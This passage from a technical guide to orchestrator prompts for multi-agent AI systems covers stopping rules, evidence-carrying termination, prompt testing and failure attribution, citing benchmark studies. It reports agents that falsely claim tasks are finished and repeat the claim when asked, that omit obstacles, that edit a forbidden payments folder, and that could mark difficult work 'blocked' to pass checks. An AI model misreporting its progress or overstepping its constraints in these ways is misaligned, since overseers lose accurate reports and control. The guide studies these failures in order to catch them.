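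Subagents can easily share bad evidence, because they often run on the same model and get their instructions from the same orchestrator. Nine subagents asked about the wrong song would all agree. The verifier therefore needs to use different evidence. If it is always wrong when the subagents' evidence is bad, checking every case with r = 0.8 gives an error rate of 11.8 percent, slightly worse than not checking. A developer can't know r in advance but could estimate it by grading a sample of unanimous answers.

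Some orchestrators have a written rule about when to verify. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), the orchestrator can order a verification step when a subagent's report reveals a gap or a disputed claim. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Its planning prompt tells the orchestrator to treat files and data from subagents as true, and adds, "Do not create verification tasks unless a clear error signal exists". A second prompt still has the orchestrator audit every subagent's output before marking a task complete. The audit compares the subagent's response with its instructions but does not rerun the work. The researchers used the same prompts for every model and did not test the rule separately, so its effect is unknown.

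A rule like this saves effort when errors produce a visible sign, such as a failed command or a missing file. The forbidden payments edit in the dependency example produced none, so the orchestrator would have had no reason to order a review. Comparing each diff with line 6 takes a single command and can be done for all 14 groups. The developer could then reserve the critic for groups that change a major version or touch code the tests don't cover, and have it review those even when nothing appears wrong.

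## Why do orchestrators stop too early or too late, and do stopping rules help?

Most harnesses let the model decide when to stop, and models often misjudge how much of a task is done. Stopping instructions change what models do, but they tend to reduce early stopping by increasing late stopping, or the reverse. For example, a prompt that made agents better at leaving finished code unchanged also made them more likely to leave partly fixed code as it was. In small tests, using code to check the actual state of the task has worked better, provided that the developer can specify what "finished" means.

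### What ends a run

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined how 17 agent frameworks decide whether to continue after each turn. In 13 of them, the decision depends on something the model generates. In three, code decides based on the program's state or a fixed limit. The documentation for the last, CrewAI, gives a maximum number of rounds but not what normally ends a run. The researchers chose well-known frameworks of different kinds, so the counts do not show how common each design is in practice.

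| What ends the run | Examples | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A reply without a tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK | A progress update or a question ends the run |
| An agreed phrase in the reply | CAMEL, AutoGen | The model omits the phrase or writes it too soon |
| A dedicated "done" tool | smolagents, Google ADK | The model calls the tool too soon or never |
| A condition in code | LlamaIndex, Dify | The condition leaves out a requirement |
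| A limit on rounds | Semantic Kernel (5 by default), Vercel AI SDK (20) | The limit cuts off unfinished work |

The first signal was the most common, and it also ends the run in the dependency example. If the orchestrator writes "Group 3 is done, and I will start on group 4 next" without calling a tool, the run ends. The mistake may not be visible in the log. For example, OpenHands, a coding agent, records any such reply as "finished", although it has a separate status for agents that are stuck.

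Reaching a limit on rounds does not show whether the work is complete, so many harnesses combine the limit with another signal. For instance, the research runs that Fei and colleagues studied ended when the agent submitted a final report or used up its budget.

### Magentic-One's progress ledger

Microsoft's Magentic-One, from 2024, is an early orchestrator with an explicit procedure for noticing that work has stalled. It runs two loops. In the outer loop, the orchestrator writes a task ledger, which contains the known facts, the facts it still has to find, some educated guesses and a plan. In the inner loop, it fills in a progress ledger before each delegation by answering five questions:

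1. Is the request fully satisfied?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is the team making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction should that agent receive?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the orchestrator writes its final answer. If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the harness adds one to a stall counter. Once the counter passes a small threshold, the orchestrator leaves the inner loop, considers what went wrong, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. Separate limits on time or attempts end a run that never succeeds.

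In this design, the model judges whether it is making progress and the code counts how often it isn't. A model that keeps repeating itself doesn't have to decide when to abandon its plan, because the code triggers a new one after the model accurately reports a lack of progress two or three times in the ledger. But the ledger doesn't help if the model wrongly answers that the request is satisfied. Microsoft's researchers found that performance on GAIA fell by 31 percent when they replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that had no ledgers. The simpler version also lacked the plan and the explicit instructions to other agents, so the result doesn't show how much the stall counter helped.

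### Can a model tell where a task stands?

The first question in Magentic-One's ledger depends on the model knowing when a task is complete. Wang and colleagues tested whether models know this on telecom tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer with a phone problem. They added an instruction to end every message to the customer with one of four tags. The tags meant that the agent still needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but had not finished, or had finished.

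A program determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that message and reading the state of the simulated environment, so the answer didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's work. The program could not distinguish the first two stages, so it accepted either tag before the agent had changed anything.

Four of the 11 models that attempted all the tasks wrote a tag in at most about 10 percent of the messages that required one. The table shows how often the other seven reported the right stage.

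| Model | Before any change | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.6 | 96% | 54% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ignore a formatting error. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, so its tag never came last in the message, and it scored zero at every stage under the original rules. Its mid-task reports were the most accurate of any model's, but a harness that parsed the tags strictly would have received no usable report from it.

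Most of the mid-task errors would not have ended a run. Among the five models that did worst at that stage, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong tags placed the agent at a stage before it had changed anything. The other 10 to 18 percent marked the task as finished. For GPT-4.1, that is roughly 9 to 17 percent of all mid-task messages. This would still be a serious problem for a harness that stopped at the first such tag, since many tasks involve several messages.

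GPT-6 Astra made the opposite error, reporting a finished task as unfinished in 70 of 135 messages, although some of this looks like reasonable caution. In 18 of those 70 messages, it had transferred the customer to a human agent, which completed the benchmark's task but did not solve the customer's problem. In another 42, the customer had not yet indicated that the problem was gone. In the 75 messages where neither was the case, it was correct 65 times. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern on a slightly smaller set of tasks, with 95 percent of its reports correct mid-task and 64 percent correct after completion. Waiting for confirmation is sensible in customer service, but an orchestrator that works unattended might keep waiting because nobody is there to confirm.

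Accurate reports did not always coincide with successful work. GPT-5.5 solved one task after giving the wrong stage in both of its mid-task reports. In a version of the benchmark without a customer, the agent ends the run by calling a "done" tool. One agent called it when the phone's connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of the 114 tasks in this version and GPT-5.5 on 30, though some of those runs may have failed for reasons other than stopping early.

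### Reminders and other attempts to improve the reports

Wang and colleagues built a second test, StageIF, to find out what would improve the reports. It has 12 scripted scenarios, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. They wrote the earlier part of each conversation themselves, so every model continued from the same point. Seven models gave a correct report in 0 to 34.5 percent of cases after the first of two steps, and in 54.4 to 97.9 percent once the task was finished.

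Unlike in the telecom tasks, models mostly erred by leaving out the tag or calling the next tool instead of reporting. In an ordinary agent loop, the agent should call the next tool after completing a step, so these scores measure how well models follow a reporting rule more than how well they understand the task.

The researchers then tried several changes:

| Change | Effect on correct reports |
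|---|---|
| State the true stage in the prompt | Closed at most about a sixth of the gap between unfinished and finished tasks |
| Require the same tag at every stage | Lowered scores by 1.5 to 22 points |
| Repeat the rule in a final reminder | Raised scores by at most 9.3 points, against gaps of 29 to 89 |
| Switch on reasoning (four models) | Changed mid-task scores by −12.5 to +7.5 points |

Models in this test often failed to report a stage that the prompt had just given them, so not knowing the stage cannot be the main problem. The reminder reduced missing tags from 25.4 to 16.6 percent at the two points where an action was possible. It made models more likely to add the tag when they wrote a message, but no more likely to write a message instead of calling a tool.

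Asking again helped only when the report was missing. When a model had left out the tag, a separate question about the current stage produced the right answer 98 percent of the time, although the right answer was always "needs information". Models that had wrongly claimed to be finished repeated the claim in all 820 attempts when asked the same question. A harness that asks "Are you sure you have finished?" may therefore only get the same false claim again.

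Models followed a simpler rule much more reliably. When the prompt asked for a signal only in the final reply, after the whole task was complete, nine models included it 99 percent of the time. This result doesn't measure how often they would send the signal too early.

In one experiment, the researchers removed the tool for the second step in the middle of a two-step task and added a note that another system would handle that step. The share of replies claiming completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent, although the second step was still undone. In a follow-up that varied the two changes separately, each tended to increase false claims. The models may have meant only that they had nothing left to do themselves. Orchestrators are often in this position, because they may lack the tools for a step they have delegated to a subagent. A stopping rule should therefore refer to the outcome of the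 whole task, as line 9 of the dependency example does, and not to whether the orchestrator has any work left.

### Comparing stop signals

Wang and colleagues also measured how the stop signal affects whether agents complete their tasks. Eight models attempted 12 two-step tasks six times under each of four designs, and a program checked whether both steps had taken place. In the first design, the harness ended the run if the model reported that it had finished or left out the stage tag. In the second, a reply without a tool call returned control to a simulated user. In the last two, code checked the state of the task and sent the agent back to work if anything was missing.

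| Stop signal | Task completed | Stopped by a missing tag | Stopped by a false "finished" tag | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage tag | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| Reply without a tool call | 53.8% | – | – | 45.5% |
| State check, basic message | 40.8% | – | – | 59.0% |
| State check, message permitting defaults | 81.1% | – | – | 18.6% |

A run counted as stalled if the agent handed control back when nobody had more information to give. Agents often did this to ask for details, and almost half the runs in the second design stalled.

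The last two rows differ only in the text that the harness sent to the agent. The better version told the agent to proceed with the information it had, use defaults for the rest and carry out the remaining steps. This roughly doubled the completion rate. The code correctly detected that the task was unfinished in both versions, but that helped little until the message also told the agent how to deal with the missing details.

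The first two designs already gave agents this permission, so the last row is the fair comparison for them. But the message came from a simulated user in one case and from the harness in the other, which may have affected the results. The stage tag also required instructions that the other designs didn't need, and its results varied by model. Two models accounted for 110 of the 131 runs that a missing tag cut short, and one model's completion rate was 25 points higher with the tag than without it.

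### The same model in ChatDev and MetaGPT

The structure around a model can determine whether it stops too early or too late. Cemri and colleagues ran two open models in both ChatDev and MetaGPT, with 100 programming tasks in each combination, and had OpenAI's o1 label the failures. These are the numbers of runs with each label:

| Label | Qwen in ChatDev | Qwen in MetaGPT | CodeLlama in ChatDev | CodeLlama in MetaGPT |
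|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| Repeating completed steps | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| No or incomplete verification | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |

With Qwen, the error reversed almost completely, probably because ChatDev's agents talk in pairs until one of them writes an agreed phrase to end the discussion, so a model that doesn't recognise the end keeps talking. In MetaGPT, each role follows a set procedure and passes its product to the next role. That gives the model fewer chances to go on too long, but also fewer chances to notice that something is missing, which would fit the higher number of runs without proper verification.

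The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because the two frameworks also differ in their prompts, roles and review phases. A cleaner experiment would change only the rule for ending a discussion. The reversal also did not occur with CodeLlama, a much weaker model that often failed to recognise the end of a discussion in both frameworks.

It is unclear how much damage these failures do. Cemri and colleagues call unawareness of termination conditions a critical failure because it appeared almost exclusively in unsuccessful runs. In the data behind that claim, it appeared in 10 percent of ChatDev's failed runs and none of its successful ones. But the percentages for the failed runs are all multiples of five, which suggests that there were only about 20 of them, so the 10 percent may be just two runs.

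### Instructions to keep going

The simplest remedy for early stopping is to tell the model not to stop. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) recommended three reminders for agents: keep going until the user's problem is solved, use tools instead of guessing, and plan before each tool call. OpenAI reported that the three together raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified by close to 20 percent. It did not publish a separate figure for the reminder to keep going, so the improvement could have come largely from the other two reminders.

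A reminder to persist discourages the model from sending a message without a tool call, which is the most common stop signal. Used alone, the reminder could also encourage the model to keep working after the task is done. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5, published later in 2025, still included an instruction to persist, but also advised developers to state the stopping conditions and say when the agent may hand control back to the user.

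A more detailed system message produced modest gains in hardware design. Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026), in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, tested agents that write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The original system message listed the available commands and asked for a thought, an action and an observation at each step. The more detailed one prescribed five steps: read every file, write a plan, make only the planned changes, run checks, and signal completion. It forbade the agent to signal completion before the code had compiled.

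| Model | Tasks passed, old → new prompt | Runs that crashed, old → new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.4% → 47.6% | 9.1% → 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.3% → 20.7% | 35.9% → 31.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% → 25.0% | 39.1% → 25.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% → 27.2% | 27.2% → 12.0% |

Yubeaton and colleagues suggest that the new prompt reduced premature submissions, but they did not count how many occurred. The percentages are consistent with a set of 92 tasks, on which Kimi gained three and GLM lost one, so chance could explain several of these changes. The fall in crashes is clearer, but the prompt's wording may not have caused it. One crash occurred because a simulation printed more output than the context window could hold, and the researchers responded to such problems by changing the tools as well as the prompt. The sample run for the new prompt also uses checking tools that the original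 agent didn't have.

Even with the new prompt, in most of the remaining failures the agent finished normally and submitted wrong code. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 64 percent of the correct runs included a simulation of the circuit, compared with 41 percent of the incorrect ones. A rule that allows the agent to finish once the code compiles therefore lets it skip simulation, the more informative test. Requiring a successful simulation would be a better condition, although the agents that ran simulations may also have had easier tasks.

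A run can also end at a reasonable point with a misleading report. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI (November 2026) reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced the omissions. In the dependency example, the "blocked" status in line 8 and the status column in line 10 are also meant to reduce omissions, by giving the orchestrator a place to report problems.

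### Permission to change nothing

Sometimes an agent should stop before making any change. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) applied the correct fix to each of 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified, then gave agents the original bug report. The right response was to leave the program as it was, though agents could add tests, comments or documentation. When prompted with only the bug report, agents using five models made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

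The researchers tried three additional instructions with two of the models. The table shows how often the agent correctly left the program alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

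The instruction to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Agents improved only when the prompt also presented making no change as acceptable. According to model-generated labels, Sonnet recognised that the bug was already fixed in roughly 80 percent of runs, whether or not the prompt allowed it to leave the code unchanged. Without that permission, it often edited the program anyway. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason had no significant effect.

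On ordinary problems with a real bug, the instruction did not noticeably lower the number of bugs fixed. It caused trouble when an earlier fix had failed. Gloaguen and colleagues created 150 such cases by applying faulty fixes from a weaker model. Given only the bug report, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7 percent of them and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3 percent. With permission to make no change, the figures rose to 81.3 and 93.6 percent.

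With the plain bug report, both models left the code alone at least as often when the fix was faulty as when it was correct. The faulty fixes came from problems the weaker model had failed to solve, which were probably harder than average. Even so, the agents seem to have had little ability to tell a working fix from a broken one. The prompt made them more willing to stop but did not help them judge when to do so.

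These instructions appeared before or after the bug report in the same message, so they might have a weaker or stronger effect in a system message. In the dependency example, a developer could add "If a package is already at its target version, run the tests and record it as unchanged." That would prevent needless edits, but the orchestrator might skip a package that somebody had upgraded without updating all the code that calls it. The rule would be safer if it also required a search for calls to functions that the new version has removed.

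### Evidence-carrying termination

The results so far suggest that a model's claim to be finished should not be enough to end a run. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) proposes that the agent must support the claim with evidence that a program can check. Liu's method, called evidence-carrying termination, is a form of completion gate, but it checks each part of the agent's answer against the record of the run.

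The method uses three documents. The contract, which the agent cannot change, lists every answer the task requires and what counts as evidence for it. The ledger contains a receipt for each tool call, showing the result, whether the call succeeded, and which item and period it covers. The certificate is the agent's request to stop. For each required answer, it gives a value, the receipts that support it, and the calculation that derives the value from them.

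When the agent submits a certificate, the program works through these checks:

1. The certificate must belong to this task and to the current version of the ledger.
2. It must contain every required answer and no forbidden extras.
3. Every receipt it cites must exist and come from a successful, validated call.
4. The receipts must cover the right item and the right period.
5. The contract must permit the calculation.
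6. The program repeats the calculation and must get the same value.

The run counts as complete only if every check passes. Otherwise, the program returns a code for the reason and the agent has to continue. The calculations come from a fixed list, such as copying a value, adding numbers or finding the largest, so the program never has to judge whether an argument is convincing.

Liu first tested the method on 36 artificial data tasks, each with eight deliberate faults, such as a missing answer, a result for the wrong date or a reference to a tool call that never took place. The program accepted none of the 288 faulty cases and all 36 sound ones. A critic from an existing agent system accepted 252 of the faulty cases. This is a weak test of the method because Liu chose faults that correspond to its checks, so the result mainly confirms that the program works as designed.

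The second test is more informative because an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash had to continue the work. In the main analysis, the agent started each of 22 new tasks three times from a point where the evidence was complete and three times from a point where something was missing.

| Who decides whether to stop | Stopped without support, of 66 incomplete starts | Refused to accept complete work, of 66 | Completed with support, of 132 |
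|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic | 47 | 0 | 84 |
| Existing critic with one recovery attempt | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Model that reads the whole record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Certificate check | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The model that read the whole record stopped fewer bad runs than the certificate check did. It also rejected almost a third of the complete runs, much like the cautious judge in Orzechowski and colleagues' file-transfer experiment, whereas the certificate check avoided both errors.

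However, it is easier to keep an agent from stopping too early than to get it to complete the task. The certificate check accepted all 66 complete starts, so only 31 of its 97 successes must have come from incomplete ones, compared with 26 for the critic with a recovery attempt. In the other 35 incomplete runs, the check kept the agent from stopping wrongly, but the agent did not complete the task within its limit of four decisions and three extra tool calls. The check also nearly doubled the average number of decisions per run, from 1.09 to 1.99, and added about 4,650 tokens.

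Applied to the dependency example, the contract would require a result for each of the 40 packages, a successful run of the full test suite after the last edit, and a list of changed files with nothing under payments/. The entry for one package might look like this:

```
answer:       image library, version 5 installed
evidence:     call 87 (list of installed versions)
calculation:  copy the version number
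```

If the orchestrator tried to finish after 25 packages, its certificate would lack 15 answers and the run would continue. If it cited a test run from before the last edit, the receipt would cover the wrong period. The program could also count the upgraded and blocked packages itself and compare its totals with those in the closing table.

The "blocked" entries are harder to check. A receipt can prove that the tests failed with version 3 and that the old version is back in place, but it can't rule out that there was an acceptable way to upgrade. An orchestrator could therefore mark every difficult package as blocked after one failed attempt and pass every check. The developer could require two different attempts or have an independent reviewer examine each blocked package, but the reviewer's verdict would again be a model's judgement.

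The method also depends on the contract and the ledger being right. If the developer forgets the payments rule, the program will approve a run that breaks it. If a tool reports a false result, the certificate will repeat the error. All of Liu's tasks had answers that a program could calculate from data. For a literature survey or a market report, a contract could require a source for every figure, but it could not specify when the research is good enough to stop.

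## How can an orchestrator prompt be tested?

A developer can test a rule by running the orchestrator on the same tasks with and without the rule, then comparing both its behaviour and its success rate. A large effect on behaviour can show up within a few dozen runs, but detecting a five-point gain in success rate usually takes hundreds. Current methods seldom find the exact step that caused a run to fail, so somebody still has to read the traces.

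### A test of one rule

Line 5 of the dependency example reads "Tell the subagent the packages, the versions and the report you expect." In the example run, the orchestrator followed it and still left the payments rule out of its message. A developer might therefore add "and copy line 6 word for word". A test of that addition has six steps:

1. **State the expected behaviour.** Every delegation message should contain the sentence "Do not change anything in the payments/ folder."
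2. **Choose a measure in the trace.** A script searches the delegation messages for that sentence, and a run passes only if all of them contain it. A second script counts edits under payments/, including edits that an agent later undid.
3. **Change one rule.** The other nine lines, the model, the tools and the limits stay the same.
4. **Repeat the runs.** The same model with the same prompt can group the packages differently each time.
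5. **Compare on the same tasks.** Both prompts start from identical copies of the same repositories.
6. **Retest when the model changes.** A new model might copy the rule without the addition, or ignore the addition.

Some of the test repositories should contain a package that cannot be upgraded without a change in the payments folder. Otherwise, both prompts will probably produce no forbidden edits, and the test won't distinguish them. Other repositories should contain no such package, so that the test can also reveal any side effects of the addition, such as subagents blocking packages that only mention payments.

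Rewriting line 5 to require all four fields of a delegation message might produce a better prompt, but the test would not show which field had helped.

### Why final success is not enough

In the example run, the orchestrator found the forbidden edit, undid it and finished with 39 packages upgraded and one blocked. With the longer line 5, the first subagent would probably have reported the problem at once, and the run would have ended with the same table. Both prompts would get the same score on a test that scored only the table, although the one with the longer line would probably have avoided a forbidden edit and a wasted delegation.

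*OrchestraBench* (2026) makes the same criticism of benchmarks that report only final success. A task sent to the wrong agent can still produce a plausible answer, and the success rate doesn't show which decision failed or how far the error spread. Process measures fill some of this gap:

| Behaviour | What to count in the trace | In the dependency example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of delegations | Calls that start a subagent | One per group, plus repeats |
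| Fit of delegations | Agreement with a plan written in advance | Packages that move together share a subagent |
| Constraint violations | Forbidden actions, including undone ones | Edits under payments/ |
| Checks | Tests and inspections before accepting a report | A diff read and a test run for each group |
| Early stop | Requirements unmet when the run ends | Packages neither upgraded nor blocked |
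| Late stop | Actions after the work is complete | Edits after the last group has passed |

Code can count most of these. Fit is harder to measure, because somebody has to decide beforehand what good delegation looks like. DecisionBench, for example, counted a delegation as correct if it went to the peer with the best measured record in the relevant skill. *OrchBench* (2026) evaluates the plan separately from the work, using a simulation to score who gets each task, in what order, and with what information.

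Another way to isolate the orchestrator is to replace its subagents. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) uses mock agents, each a single model call that receives the correct answer in advance. If a run then goes wrong, a broken tool or missing data is unlikely to be the cause. In the dependency example, a mock subagent could always report that the date library needs a change under payments/, and the developer could check whether the orchestrator marks the package as blocked. The developer would still need some complete runs to check whether a real subagent obeys the copied rule.

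### MS-Eval and the fit of delegations

For each task in MS-Eval, the benchmark with the compulsory planner, Ding and colleagues also specified an ideal plan that sets out which subtasks the orchestrator should delegate, when, and to what kind of subagent. The tasks cover eight kinds of work, including course management, online shops and academic research. The researchers judged that 89 tasks call for delegation and 77 do not. The match score in the table combines the share of the orchestrator's delegated subtasks that were in the plan with the share of the plan's subtasks that it delegated.

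| Setup, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Needed delegation missed | Unneeded delegation | Match with plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| General subagents, optional planner | 52.8% | 9.0% | 27.1% |
| General subagents, compulsory planner | 15.7% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Specialist subagents, optional planner | 16.8% | 57.1% | 47.4% |
| Ideal plan written into the prompt | 2.2% | 1.3% | 92.5% |

Despite its better overall score, the specialist setup delegated unnecessarily almost as often as the one with the compulsory planner.

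The benchmark mostly measures agreement with the annotators' plans, which the orchestrator normally cannot see. Only the last row comes close to testing whether an orchestrator follows stated coordination rules, and there it followed them almost perfectly. Although it delegated well by the annotators' definition, it solved about as many of the tasks it delegated as a single agent did. On solved tasks it needed roughly 13 percent fewer steps by the benchmark's count, at about 3.2 times the cost. (The benchmark gives a cost score of 23.6 percent, which is the single agent's cost divided by the sum of both costs.)

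Differences between models support the same conclusion. With specialist subagents, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 93.5 percent of the tasks that didn't call for delegation. Kimi-K3 failed to delegate on half of the tasks that did, but it was the only one of eight models to beat a single agent on success, steps and cost. It came fourth overall because the overall score multiplies these gains by how closely the model matched the annotators' plan. The annotators had favoured parallel work and keeping exploration out of the main agent's context, so a model that found another good approach lost points. A developer who writes ideal plans for a test should check that following them improves the results.

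The study also shows why a single run per task can mislead. Ding and colleagues sorted 1,328 comparisons between a run with subagents available and a run without them. The run with subagents available did better in 625, but in 305 of those the main agent had solved the task alone. Those 305 gains must therefore come from the different prompt and tools or from chance.

### Formal tests for stopping

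Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define ten kinds of failure as conditions that a program can look for in a trace. Their system, AgentScope, first turns the trace into a graph of steps, each labelled with its purpose, action and result. In simplified notation, these are the conditions for the two stopping failures:

```
Missed termination:     a final answer f exists,
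                        and at least one agent step follows f,
                        and continued(f, later steps) is true

Premature termination:  goalMet(last output, endReq(history)) is false
```

The function endReq collects the required output format and the requirements for finishing from the first step that states any. The functions continued and goalMet are questions that a language model answers. Their definitions specify what the model decides and which steps it sees, but the answers still depend on its judgement.

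In the dependency example, endReq would return the conditions in lines 9 and 10. Stopping with a table of 25 packages would count as premature termination. Continuing on to tidy comments after writing a complete table would count as missed termination.

An orchestrator that tidied the comments before writing its table would pass, because the test checks for a final answer rather than finished work. A table with 40 invented entries might pass too, since goalMet checks only the last output. For this task, code can do better by replaying the edits, as Wang and colleagues did to check agents' stage reports, and finding the first moment when every package is upgraded or blocked and all tests pass. A run stopped early if it ended before that moment, and late if it made any edits afterward.

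### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a prompt succeeds in 80 percent of runs and a new version would succeed in 85 percent. The developer wants at most a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and an 80 percent chance of detecting the real one (the power). If all runs are independent, the number needed for each prompt is

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.80)²
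  = 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025
  ≈ 902
```

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much single runs vary. Because the divisor is the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The full comparison here takes about 1,800 runs.

Running both prompts on the same tasks can reduce this considerably. Many tasks are so easy or so hard that both versions get the same result, and only the others help to tell the prompts apart. If the new version gains a share g of the tasks and loses a share l, the number of tasks needed is

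```
n = 7.84 × [(g + l) − (g − l)²] / (g − l)²
```

| Gained | Lost | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 12% | 902 | 1,804 |
| 12.5% | 7.5% | 620 | 1,240 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 306 | 612 |

All three rows describe the same rise of five points. The first row applies when a task's result with one prompt doesn't help predict its result with the other, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed. The last row is often more realistic. When Chen, Peng and colleagues required GPT-5.2 to write tests, the result changed on 54 of 500 software problems, or 10.8 percent. At that rate, about 330 tasks would be enough to detect a five-point gain.

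Thirty runs on each of 30 tasks give a precise success rate for those tasks but provide little evidence about others. If a rule helps only with date libraries, and one of the 30 repositories uses one, more repeats will not correct the impression that the rule helps with one task in 30. A few repeats per task help show how much results vary by chance, but after that, additional runs are usually more useful on different tasks. Because repeats of the same task are not independent, the developer should average them for each task before comparing the prompts.

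Testing whether a prompt changes behaviour often takes far fewer runs than testing whether it changes the success rate. Suppose the old line 5 leads the orchestrator to copy the payments rule into every message in 60 percent of runs, and the new one does so in 95 percent. The same formula gives 18 runs per prompt, but it is only approximate for such small numbers, so 25 would be safer. It makes sense to run this test first, because if the addition doesn't change the messages, there is little point in doing hundreds of runs to see whether it changes the outcome.

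The developer should also choose the main measure in advance. With ten independent measures and a 5 percent significance level, the chance that at least one shows a difference by accident is 40 percent.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

When a run fails, the developer needs to know which agent made the decisive error and at which step. Researchers test methods for finding that error on traces of runs where they inserted it themselves, so they already know the answer, and on traces of runs that failed naturally, where people had to find the cause.

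Bi and colleagues inserted errors into successful runs and kept 303 traces. A model that read the whole trace, with the list of failure types in its prompt, found the exact step in 2 to 4 percent of cases and the type in 18 to 21 percent. With the same models, AgentScope found the step in 28 to 31 percent and the type in 42 to 46 percent. The inserted errors came from the same ten types that AgentScope checks for, which probably improved its results. On 58 natural failures from hand-built agent systems, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 found 22 percent of the steps, about the same as a model that read the trace one step at a time.

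*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap between inserted and natural errors. Its method learns from labelled failures which words and word fragments distinguish the faulty step from the others in the same run, rather than using a language model to judge the trace.

| Failures | Number | Exact step found by RecordRoute |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | 6,257 | 90.9% |
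| Natural, from CatchBench | 126 | 37.5% |
| Natural, from TraceElephant | 218 | 27.1% |

The traces with inserted errors have only about six steps each, compared with 27 in TraceElephant. The inserted errors may also be recognisable by their style. When the researchers hid the content words and the task, accuracy fell only to 86.8 percent, so the method can't have depended much on understanding what went wrong. For agent frameworks that were missing from its training data, the method found 49.0 percent of the inserted errors, slightly less than the 49.4 percent it would have found by always choosing the last step.

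Failures in long runs are even harder to trace. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 natural failures with an average of 156 steps. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, their own method found the exact step at fault in 24.1 percent of cases, compared with 13.2 percent for the best of five other methods. Their method named the responsible role in 51.1 percent of cases, but always choosing the role most often responsible in each source of traces would have been right in 40.3 percent.

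People also find it difficult to identify the cause of a failure. When two annotators independently examined the same run, they agreed on the role responsible 66.1 percent of the time and on the step 40.3 percent. Experts settled the disagreements, but some failures may not have a single obvious cause. Suppose an orchestrator leaves the payments rule out of a message and the subagent then edits the folder. Under the benchmark's rules, the instruction is the cause if it already contains the error, and otherwise the subagent's step is. Neither case describes an omitted rule well.

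These methods are more useful for producing a shortlist. On the CatchBench failures, the three steps RecordRoute ranked as most suspicious included the marked one 77.8 percent of the time. The developer can read those steps, correct the suspected message and rerun the task several times from that point. If most of these reruns succeed and most reruns with the original message fail, the message probably caused the failure.

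### Errors by model-based judges

Some measures require interpreting text, such as deciding whether a delegation message states the boundaries clearly. Developers often use a language model as the judge, and its mistakes affect the comparison even when they are the same for both prompts.

Suppose a judge detects 77 percent of real violations, as the MAST annotator did with failures in general, and wrongly reports a violation in 5 percent of clean runs. A new prompt reduces the true violation rate from 20 to 10 percent. The judge would report

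```
Old prompt:  0.77 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 19.4%
New prompt:  0.77 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 12.2%
```

The measured improvement is 7.2 points instead of 10, and detecting it takes about 400 runs per prompt, up from about 200.

More runs will not make the comparison fair if the new prompt also changes the judge's mistakes. For example, a rule that makes subagents end every report with a section headed "Verification" could lead a judge to credit them with more checking, whether or not they did any. The developer should hide which prompt produced each trace and give the judge access to the files as well as the text. The developer can also grade a sample of traces from each prompt by hand. If the judge is more lenient towards one prompt, its scores can't show which prompt is better.

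Asking a judge narrower questions may help. AgentScope uses separate questions, such as whether an action fits the previous step or whether a tool call is valid, and supplies only the relevant steps. It did much better on inserted errors than a judge given one general question, although the systems also differed in other ways. A text search and a list of changed files are enough to check the payments rule without a judge.

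### Turning failures into new rules

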